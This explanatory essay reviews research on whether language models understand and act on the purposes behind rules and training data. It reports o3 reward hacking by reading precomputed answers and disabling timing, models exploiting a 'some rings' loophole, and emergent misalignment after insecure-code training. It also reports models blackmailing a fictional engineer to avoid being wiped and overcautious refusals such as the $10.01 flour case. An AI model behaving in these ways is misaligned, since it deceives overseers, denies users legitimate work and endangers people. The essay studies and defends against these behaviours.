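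In the odder of the two cases where an agent skill didn't apply, the skill document was about building applications that search through text, but the task was to maintain a library that programmers use to build them. The agent apparently noticed the mismatch. But it concluded that the task was out of scope, and left out example files that the user had asked for. It should have ignored the document and continued with the task.

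Most evaluations record only whether the model opened the document or called the tool, so they can't separate these causes. Evaluators could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether the tool could do what the user wanted. If it said no but still called the tool when given the task, ignorance would be a poor explanation. Even then, the model might have noticed the mismatch only because it was asked.

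## Can models reason from the purpose of a rule, and do they act on it?

Suppose a household bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the rule as worded but leaves the floor clean, while a barefoot guest with dirty feet follows it and dirties the floor. A model that judges these guests only by the rule's wording ignores its purpose.

### A rule's wording and its purpose

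Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, put cases like these to people and to models. They first released the work in March 2025 and have since extended it. Every rule came with four kinds of case:

| Guest | Breaks the wording | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wears dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Wears brand-new shoes | Yes | No |
| Is barefoot, with very dirty feet | No | Yes |
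| Is barefoot, with clean feet | No | No |

The other rules banned dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and the shooting of wild animals. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that someone had broken the rule.

Both a rule's wording and its purpose affected the ratings, for people and for every model. In cases from an earlier study, breaking the wording raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points, and defeating the purpose raised them by 1.7 to 2.6. Wording changed people's ratings by 3.1 points.

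Those cases were online before the models' training data ended, so the models might have been repeating published results. Nunes and colleagues wrote a matching set of new cases after the training cut-offs. Wording and purpose still affected every model's ratings. Unexpectedly, people gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new cases, and so did all four models. Memorised answers can't easily explain the models' shift, because nobody had yet published human answers to the new cases.

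But the new cases closely resembled the old ones. For example, a guide dog became a service dog, and a naughty monkey became a squawking parrot. A model could have learned the general pattern from legal writing, where the ban on vehicles in the park is a stock example. That would still be more than rote memory, and law students presumably learn the pattern in much the same way.

Later experiments brought the total to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The effects of wording and purpose persisted after changes to the instructions and a reversal of the rating scale. In four smaller models from 2025, the correlation with people's average ratings was typically about 0.91 and never below 0.77. Longer reasoning made little difference for most models.

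One experiment did find signs of imitation. People rely more on a rule's purpose when they have four seconds to answer, and more on its wording when they have to wait 15 seconds. Mentioning these times in a prompt doesn't change how long a model has to compute its answer, so there is no obvious reason for its judgments to change. Those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 didn't, but those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people's. This effect depended much more on the exact prompt than the effects of wording and purpose did.

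In the same experiment, models differed in how they weighed a rule's wording against its purpose. Claude 3 Opus judged that someone had broken the rule in 89% to 98% of cases like the new shoes, but in only 18% to 24% of cases like the dirty feet. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 54% to 70% and 46% to 49%. Claude 3 Opus therefore relied mostly on the wording, although purpose had some influence.

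These results are the best evidence here that models can reason from a purpose. Still, the cases stated each rule's purpose, so the models didn't have to infer it. The models also judged only other people's actions.

### Refusing to pay an extra cent

Models look much more rigid when they have to decide what to do. In one scenario from *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025), a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and sets a limit of $10, but the flour costs $10.01. When people faced this choice, 92.3% bought the flour. Most of the 13 models tested, which included o1 and Claude Opus 4, almost always refused.

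The 303 people in the study also considered how far a request went beyond a rule. 90.6% refused to deliver to an address 15 miles outside a delivery area, but 59.6% agreed when the address was 0.01 miles outside. The models usually refused at either distance, although Google's Gemini models were more flexible than the rest.

Prompting the models to reason more helped little. When told to consider the consequences, GPT-4o generated the argument that spending the extra cent might upset the friend. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average difference between GPT-4o mini's refusal rates and people's only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

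GPT-4o took purpose into account in the experiment on rules, but the two studies don't establish that it understands purposes and ignores them when it acts, because they asked different questions. Buying the flour does break the friend's rule, and the decision is whether to make an exception. Someone spending another person's money may have good reason to be strict, and the scenario didn't explain the $10 limit. GPT-4o also suggested telling the friend about the price, which the yes-or-no format didn't allow for. A fairer test of the gap between judgment and action would use the same case for both.

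### Correct definitions and wrong applications

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could use concepts they had just defined correctly. In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised the mistake. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

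Their argument is about how many questions it takes to test understanding. They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which labels each definition or example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*. A small set of questions S is enough to test people if:

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S implies f = f\*, for every interpretation f that a person might hold

The condition covers only human interpretations. A model that misinterprets a concept in a way no person would may answer everything in S correctly and still make mistakes elsewhere.

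Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as sufficient for people, and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, their error rates were:

| Task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 28% |
| Produce an example that meets given constraints | 40% |
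| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% |

The paper gives the first figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate on that task so that random guessing scores 1. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the doubling confusing but mistakenly halves the other two figures as well.

The post's main objection, a more serious one, is that the study didn't test any people, even though students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The argument requires these errors to be peculiar to models, and the study can't establish that without a human comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter version of S, which required correct answers about several examples as well as a definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples. The researchers also list mistakes that they think no one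 who understood the concept would make, but the list doesn't show how often people make mistakes.

Some of the errors may also come from a lack of skill, just as a person can know what a sonnet is and be unable to write one. A separate test avoids part of this problem by comparing a model with itself. The model produced something that was meant to fit a concept, or meant not to, and then judged in a fresh conversation whether it did. GPT-4o's judgment didn't match what was intended about 32% of the time, compared with under 2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 also rarely contradicted itself, yet it misclassified nearly a quarter of the examples in the main test, so consistency is evidently not enough for a correct grasp of a concept.

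### Checking the reasons a model gives

A sensible explanation doesn't guarantee that the reasons in it shaped the model's output. Nunes and colleagues read a small sample of the reasoning that models wrote before judging whether someone had broken a rule. This reasoning tended to focus on the rule's wording, even when only its purpose was at stake, and seldom mentioned purpose. Yet purpose did affect the models' judgments, so anyone relying on the written reasoning would have underestimated the influence of purpose.

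An explanation that names part of the input is easier to check, because a tester can remove that part. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) used this test on Tulu 2, an older model built on Llama 2. For example, the model might classify "I hate waking up early" as negative and name "hate" as the most important word. The researchers would then blank out "hate" and ask for the classification again. If the classification changed, they counted the explanation as faithful.

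In a test of positive and negative sentiment, only 12% of the 7-billion-parameter model's explanations passed. This figure is less damning than it looks. Doi and colleagues also measured the influence of every word w directly:

influence of w = P(answer | text) − P(answer | text with w blanked out)

Many answers depend on several words, so blanking out the most influential one changed the answer only 34% of the time. Even a model that always named the right word would have scored only about 34%. Training on explanations built from these words raised the model's score to 30%. Training on one style of explanation also improved other styles, such as rewriting a sentence so that its classification would change.

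Such training can change a model's behaviour, so the model's explanations might describe how it behaved before the training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues investigated this with Qwen3 8B in *Introspective Coupling* (2026). In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and asked the model how its answer would change without the hint. They then removed the hint, ran the model again and checked whether its prediction was right.

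They trained the model on correct explanations of its original behaviour. The loss had two parts:

loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

The second part penalised the model for changing its ordinary answers, and λ set the size of the penalty. Some answers still changed, and in those cases the explanations matched the model's new behaviour 79% of the time, although it had been trained only on explanations of its old behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this match introspective coupling. The figure was 82% in a task about moral judgments and 63% in one about refusals. Without the penalty, behaviour changed more, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the new one.

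The researchers also copied internal activity from one prompt to another. Changes that altered the model's answer tended to alter its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answer and the explanation came to depend on some of the same internal information. Guo and colleagues don't claim that the model is aware of its own reasoning or has access to all of it.

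None of these cues was a purpose, but the same method would work for one, such as fitting a translation to a four-word display.

### Knowing what someone wants and doing something else

A worker whose boss asks for "some paper" in the printer could comply by putting in a single sheet. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested whether models would exploit this kind of loophole while knowing what the other person meant. In one experiment, they told each model to keep as many gold rings as possible but to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of the rings.

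When asked separately, Llama 3.1 70B always said that the user wanted more than one ring or other object. But when it had to hand the objects over, it gave only one in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole by giving only one, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models generally gave more. Llama usually gave one even when it had 10,000, so scarcity doesn't explain its behaviour.

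Misunderstanding is therefore a poor explanation for why the model gave away only one ring. It had been told to keep as many as possible, so giving one away was arguably the best way to follow both instructions. The experiment shows that a model can identify what a user wants and still prioritize a conflicting goal, but not that it would exploit the loophole without being given that goal.

A related experiment on taxes is harder to interpret. The models had to apply an ambiguous tax law, and larger ones tended to choose whichever reading led to a lower bill. But many of them also predicted that the government would prefer people to pay less, so this choice didn't necessarily go against the intention they had attributed to the government.

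In other cases, nobody has told the model to work against the user. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a program to do a calculation quickly. o3's program looked up the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and stopped the system from timing it properly.

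When METR asked o3 whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. After reward hacking on some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions did fit, so it wasn't simply agreeing with any suggestion of wrongdoing. On one task, telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped, and it still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. Across a broad set of tasks, however, METR found such behaviour in only 0.7% of runs.

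METR asked about the user's intention only after o3 had written its plan, so o3 might not have considered it earlier. *BAITBENCH* (2026) looked for signs of awareness in the runs themselves. It gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut, which the agents did not take in 42.9% of runs. Six of the seven showed awareness of what they were doing in at least 88% of the runs where they took it, according to a language model that judged the records.

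A model can be aware that it is taking a shortcut without knowing that nobody wants it. DeepSeek V4 Pro questioned whether the shortcut was valid in only 1.1% of the runs where it took one, and presented it as a successful strategy in 77.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut in 34.7% of its shortcut runs. Those runs are the clearest examples of an agent submitting work despite doubting that it served the purpose of the task.

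### Is the gap a failure of understanding?

People who cheat on their expenses usually know what the expenses policy is for. The same may be true of o3, since METR argues that its problem was a conflict with the user's goals rather than an inability to understand them. If a model can explain what is wrong with a bad action, taking that action is only weak evidence that it didn't understand. The explanation is also weak evidence that the purpose guides what the model does, and a skill's purpose matters to users mainly because it should affect the result.

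A model could know a rule's purpose and fail to act on it for several reasons, and changing the conditions would help to separate them. If a competing goal is responsible, the model should act on the purpose once that goal is removed. Choi and colleagues could have tested this by dropping the instruction to keep the rings. If the model knows the purpose but doesn't consider it, asking about it beforehand should help, as a check before translation did with hateful texts. If the model lacks the skill to carry out what it knows, it should succeed on easier versions of the task.

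Suppose a model says that a display with room for only four words needs a very short translation, then writes "The train to Ulm is not running today". It may be following another instruction to translate every word, may not have thought about the display while translating, or may be bad at counting words. If it still writes the long sentence after a tester has ruled out these explanations, its remark about the display was probably just something it had learned to say about translation.

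## Do models pick up the purpose implied by their training examples?

Suppose a model is trained on German notices paired with English translations that leave out the word "not", so that a notice saying the train to Ulm is not running today becomes "The train to Ulm is running today". The model might learn only to drop negations. Or it might learn something about the kind of translator who would do this, such as one who wants to strand travellers, and then behave badly in tasks unrelated to translation. But if every request had asked for a wrong translation for students to correct, a helpful translator would have written the same sentences.

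Training can teach a model more than the examples contain. After training on word-by-word German translations, Llama 2 also translated Chinese literally. This habit was still limited to translation, but models can also learn things that apply well beyond the task in their examples.

### Insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) extends an experiment the team first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The requests didn't mention security. In one, the user wanted a function to copy a file, and the code also gave everyone permission to change the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time when given similar requests.

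The fine-tuned model also misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code, a pattern the researchers call emergent misalignment. They asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. For example, when a user complained about her husband, the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman.

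The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. These figures don't show how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the questions. The effect also appeared in a base model, so it doesn't depend on earlier instruction tuning. Other groups have produced it by training models on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice.

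### The same code for a class

Betley and colleagues' most informative control kept the same insecure code in the responses, but the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the misbehaviour. The researchers suggest that it depends on the intent the model perceives behind the responses.

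One way to express this is to compare how well two kinds of assistant explain a training example:

P(response | malicious assistant, request) / P(response | helpful assistant, request)

Suppose a malicious assistant would answer an ordinary coding request with insecure code half the time, and a helpful one would do so once in 1,000 times (these numbers are invented). The malicious assistant is then 500 times as likely to give such an answer. If the user asks for insecure code, both assistants would supply it, so the example reveals little about which one is answering. Training need not involve this calculation, but if it made the model more like whichever assistant best explained the examples, insecure code would make the model more malicious mainly when users hadn't asked for it.

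Giving a legitimate reason stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects, but didn't teach the models when insecure code was useful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) gave new coding requests to models trained on the classroom version. These models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the classroom explanation. A model that had learned what the insecure code was for would have written it only for people teaching or studying security.

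Models may infer a type of character rather than a purpose. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless but unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and this model too gave some misaligned answers. They propose that the model perceived malicious intent in these examples as well. But people don't praise recorder solos to hurt anyone, so a simpler explanation seems to be that the model associated odd tastes with an unpleasant or contrary character.

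*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on an experiment that shows such an inference more clearly. The training data mixed 3,000 ordinary responses with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography in details such as his favourite composer, Wagner. The questions paired with those 90 answers asked for an unusual format. After training, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler in 31% of its responses when the question asked for that format.

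*Emergent misalignment* can also be explained without intent. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn a harmful task narrowly, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. In the terms used for the CoinRun agent, the broad solution has an advantage in the prior, P(R). This doesn't rule out inferred intent. The examples could make a malicious character plausible, and the advantage of general solutions could then cause the model to adopt that character everywhere. But because there is an explanation without intent, broad misbehaviour alone is weak evidence that the model has inferred anything about why people write insecure code.

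### Adding an explanation to flawed data

If a classroom request can limit the spread of bad behaviour, developers could add a similar explanation to other flawed training data. Two groups proposed this in October 2025 and called it inoculation prompting. In Tan and colleagues' simplest experiment, the training data contained correct answers to mathematics questions, but in Spanish and in capital letters. The researchers wanted to teach GPT-4.1 to use capitals without teaching it to answer in Spanish.

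The researchers added an instruction that asked for the unwanted trait and left everything else unchanged. A shortened example looks like this:

| Version | Instruction | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell? | NATALIA VENDIÓ 72 CLIPS EN TOTAL |
| Inoculated | You always speak in Spanish. | The same | The same |

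Researchers fine-tuned the model on inoculated examples, which paired answers in capitalized Spanish with an added instruction to answer in Spanish. They then gave it ordinary requests without that instruction. It almost never answered in Spanish, but still often wrote in capitals. When the added instruction asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without the capitals.

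The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples of insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes. In all three cases, models trained with this instruction gave far fewer misaligned answers when tested without it. They still wrote insecure code, as did the models trained on the classroom version.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested smaller models on four kinds of flawed data:

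| Model | Flaw in the training data | Added instruction, in substance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | Programs return the answer to one test instead of solving the problem | Write code that works only for this test |
| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance always have high ratings | Reviews that mention ambiance have higher ratings |
| Gemma 2B | The user's solution is always right, and the response praises it | The user's solution is correct |
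| Qwen2 7B | Replies to Reddit posts are persuasive but abusive | Write a mean and disrespectful reply |

Suitable instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour in each case and mostly preserved the skill the data was meant to teach. With two of the four instructions tested on the programming data, Qwen2 wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat.

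The method could work simply by leaving the model less to learn. Wichers and colleagues express this with a rough formula for how much training increases an unwanted trait on ordinary prompts:

increase = k × (level in the training data − level the instruction already produces)

Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes 10% of the time, or 80% when given an instruction saying that the user is right, and the training examples show agreement 90% of the time. Fine-tuning would have to add 80 points without the instruction but only 10 with it. The factor k is the share of this 10-point increase that carries over to prompts without the instruction. If k is 1, the model ends up agreeing with users' mistakes 20% of the time on ordinary prompts.

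The formula predicts that an instruction inoculates better if it produces more of the unwanted behaviour before training. This was broadly true in four tests, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, Qwen2's programming task, the instructions worked even though none of them produced any cheating before training, so the formula can't be the whole explanation.

### Inferred purpose or learned cue?

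Tan and colleagues describe the added instruction as "explaining away" the apparent malice, just as the classroom request does. But the model might instead learn to misbehave whenever the prompt contains that instruction or similar text. These two explanations lead to different predictions about which instructions should work and what should trigger the behaviour later.

The wording of an instruction matters, so not just any distinctive text can serve as a cue. An instruction saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error reduced emergent misalignment. A very similar instruction without that statement did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in the programming language C#, worked much worse than relevant ones.

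Those results show that the model must link the instruction to the behaviour, but not that it must see a purpose. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gives no innocent reason for writing insecure code, and it still worked. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers accompanied by "You are Alice", and it still used Spanish as Bob. When they used "You are a helpful assistant" in the second stage, or skipped the first stage, it spoke German as Bob too. Being called Alice is no reason to speak German, so a learned association between the name and the language was enough to keep the German from spreading to Bob.

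Sometimes an instruction only loosely associated with a trait was enough to stop the model from learning it. In another test, GPT-4.1 was trained on number lists written by another copy of the model that had been told to love owls. This training raised the rate at which it named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Instructions to love owls and to hate owls were equally effective at preventing this increase, but an instruction to love birds did not prevent it. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than whether the instruction was to love or hate owls.

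Wichers and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to wording. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced Gemma's tendency to agree with mistakes, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave", a change that a person who understood the reason for the instruction would hardly notice.

### What brings the behaviour back

The strongest evidence for a learned cue comes from changing the prompts after training. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the classroom experiment with GPT-4.1. On the standard questions, the models gave almost no misaligned answers, as before. The researchers then put the same questions in a message about preparing class materials, and the message also stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. The share of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. One answer to a question about gender roles was that women belong in the kitchen.

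No teacher had asked for bigotry, and the message explicitly ruled out deliberate errors, so a model that had learned to write flawed code because teachers needed it should have answered normally. Models trained on secure code did answer normally, so the classroom wording alone was not responsible. Tan and colleagues had already seen a small effect when they told such models "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". However, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time in Dubiński and colleagues' test, so the result may not hold for every model.

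Instructions with the opposite meaning can also trigger the behaviour. To inoculate GPT-4.1 against the Hitler answers, Dubiński and colleagues added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. In nine of ten training runs, the model then almost never claimed to be Hitler when the instruction was absent. But restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, compared with 31% without inoculation. Some of the models also made the claim when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between runs, and with another inoculation prompt, only very similar wording triggered the claim.

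Such cues don't require an added instruction. In a separate experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A cue needn't be a particular set of words, though. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% of the time when told to be malicious. The paper compares other prompts with the inoculation prompt by the similarity of their text and of the internal activity they produce. Internal similarity better predicted which prompts would bring the behaviour back, with a rank correlation of 0.89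 against 0.67 for text similarity. The model may therefore be responding to something more abstract than wording, such as the character a prompt suggests. That would still be a cue, because it would determine when the behaviour appears without showing that the model knows what the behaviour is for.

### How much of the benefit comes from the cue?

If the model ties the unwanted behaviour to the added instruction, it might do the same with the behaviour that developers want. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines this in seven experimental setups. Varying the instruction's wording during training made it a less consistent cue, which restored the wanted behaviour on ordinary prompts but also brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. Part of inoculation's apparent success must therefore have come from confining everything the model learned to prompts that resembled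 the training prompts.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives figures for one task that show the same trade-off. It measures how much of the unwanted behaviour leaks into ordinary prompts, from 0 to 1, and how much of the wanted behaviour the model retains:

| Training method | Qwen: leakage | Qwen: retained | Gemma: leakage | Gemma: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 0.887 | 89.7% | 0.769 | 94.5% |
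| One fixed instruction | 0.285 | 19.3% | 0.194 | 14.3% |
| Reworded instructions | 0.645 | 71.7% | 0.220 | 23.2% |
| Stratified instructions | 0.137 | 96.2% | 0.124 | 77.0% |

The last row uses a method from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). Training examples with the flaw keep the inoculation instruction, while clean examples come with neutral, unrelated or opposite instructions. The training data therefore includes cases where the flawed behaviour doesn't apply, much as adding translation directions taught models not to write English every time. This method produced less leakage than the fixed instruction and preserved far more of the wanted behaviour. But developers have to know which examples are flawed, and the model may learn when to behave differently without learning why.

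### Training that includes the reason

The best evidence that explanations matter comes from training on responses that include them. Dubiński and colleagues had Qwen3 32B deliberately answer trivia questions incorrectly, as if playing a game, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on the results. One version of the training data included Qwen's reasoning, which could mention that the user wanted a wrong answer, and the other kept only the answer. On other questions with the original instruction, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time when trained with the reasoning and 6.3% when trained without it.

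Dubiński and colleagues also compare the 3.1% with 18.4% in an earlier experiment, but the 18.4% came from a model that hadn't reasoned at all. The smaller difference is the fairer measure of what the reasoning contributed. It fits the idea that an explanation limits what the model infers about its own character, though the reasoning could also have changed the training in other ways, such as by making the responses longer.

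It also seems to help if the model produces the flawed responses itself. After training on its own wrong answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original instruction, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. This may partly explain an Anthropic result that Dubiński and colleagues discuss. Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where models generate their own attempts and reason before acting. When its researchers instead fine-tuned a model on finished attempts with permission to cheat added afterward, misalignment remained.

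None of these experiments kept the setting the same and changed only the purpose. Researchers could do this with the faulty translations of the Ulm notice. They would train one model on requests where the user says a class will correct the translations, and another on requests where the user says a class will rely on them to travel. The class setting, the mistakes and most of the wording would be identical. If models infer purpose from their training, the second model should behave worse on unrelated questions.

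## Does teaching a model the reasons change how it behaves in new situations?

A user who asks for faulty translations "for a class" gives a model only a few words to infer the purpose from. Developers can explain the reasons at length during training, either by adding an explanation to each training response or by having the model read about the reasons before it sees any demonstrations. Researchers have tried both, mostly to stop models from doing harm rather than to teach ordinary skills.

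### Explaining a refusal

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described simulations in which models could harm people to protect themselves or their goals. In the best-known one, a model that handles a company's email learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to expose him. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use.

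*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of its models. The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios like the tests, each with a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused to act unethically and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them, but this reduced the behaviour surprisingly little.

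They then generated the responses again with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training, so only its effect on the responses remained. The assistant still resisted every time, but it discussed its values more. The results are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

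| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| The assistant resists temptation | About 30 million | 15% |
| The assistant resists and deliberates about ethics | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| The assistant advises users on their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The second and third rows demonstrate the same action, so the difference must come from the text around it. But the assistant also gave a reason in one of the plainer transcripts, where it declined to sabotage a rival system because doing so "would compromise my integrity". So this isn't quite a comparison between giving reasons and giving none. The extra instructions also changed which values the responses expressed, such as openness and deference to human decisions. The model may have learned those values without learning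 much from the arguments for them.

The data in the last row, which Anthropic calls "difficult advice", is more interesting because it differs so much from the tests. The user has the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid needs human approval for any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of the network. He wants to raise the limit because attackers now move faster than his staff. The rule dates from 2019, when an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude reasons from the purpose of the rule, much like someone asking whether brand-new shoes would dirty the floor. It asks why the 2019 outage happened and whether anyone has fixed the cause. It suggests automating measures that are easy to reverse and keeping people in charge of the riskier ones.

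A model trained on such conversations also behaved better as an agent with tools, even though the conversations involved no tools. It scored best among the experimental models on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. The small set of conversations thus taught the model something that carried over to unfamiliar situations. Training on a larger set of scenarios like the tests had mostly failed to do this, and it had not improved results on held-out measures.

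It is less clear what the training taught the model. Claude wrote the advice in several steps, and in the last step it rewrote each response using the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19% instead of about 1%. The prompt that produced the unrevised responses already encouraged Claude to follow the constitution, so general encouragement wasn't enough to reach the lower rate. The rewriting could have improved the reasons, the advice itself or both, and the researchers don't separate these effects.

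Anthropic tested its own models, and outsiders can't retrain Claude to check the results. The company also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, those scores are little evidence about the effect of teaching reasons, because Anthropic trained both models on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Opus 4.5. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new simulations and found that newer models, including Claude, still sometimes took actions nobody had authorised.

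### Reading about the reasons first

The constitution contains many principles, and a conversation can illustrate only a few of them. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also trained models on documents about the constitution before the chat training. Claude wrote these documents in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and also wrote stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories describe the characters' thoughts, so they show the reasons for their actions. With a large set of documents and stories, none of them designed around the tests, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

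Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less often. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had absorbed the constitution to some degree rather than just memorised it, but that doesn't follow, because training on more documents could improve recall and behaviour separately.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, test the idea on open models and with more controls. A model spec, like Claude's constitution, is a developer's description of how a model should behave. Their method adds a stage, called midtraining, between ordinary pre-training and training on demonstrations of the behaviour. In this stage, the model trains on invented documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

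In their clearest demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things or just for certain cheeses. Before fine-tuning, the researchers had trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and the other on documents that explained them by American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

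As with the coin at the end of the level, the cheese conversations are equally probable under both values, so they can't favour either. The documents remedy this by changing the prior, P(R), which then determines which value the model learns. Training on the documents alone had a smaller effect on preferences, so the two stages apparently worked together.

That last point has held up only in part. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as the released material allowed, on six models. If T is the strength of the value a model shows, the joint effect of documents and cheese conversations is:

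joint effect = T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

A result is positive if the documents had a larger effect when the cheese conversations followed them. Testing six models on two values gave twelve results, of which six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the model in the original experiment, the effect appeared for American values but not for affordability. In three models, the documents about America had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations. Much of the influence therefore seems to come from exposure to documents about a value, rather than from using the value to interpret the conversations.

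Li and colleagues also tried their method on simulations like the one with Kyle. Their spec explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It even drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations that included written reasoning, while the tests put the model in charge of a company's email:

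| Harmful choices | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| After demonstrations only | 48% | 14% |
| After documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

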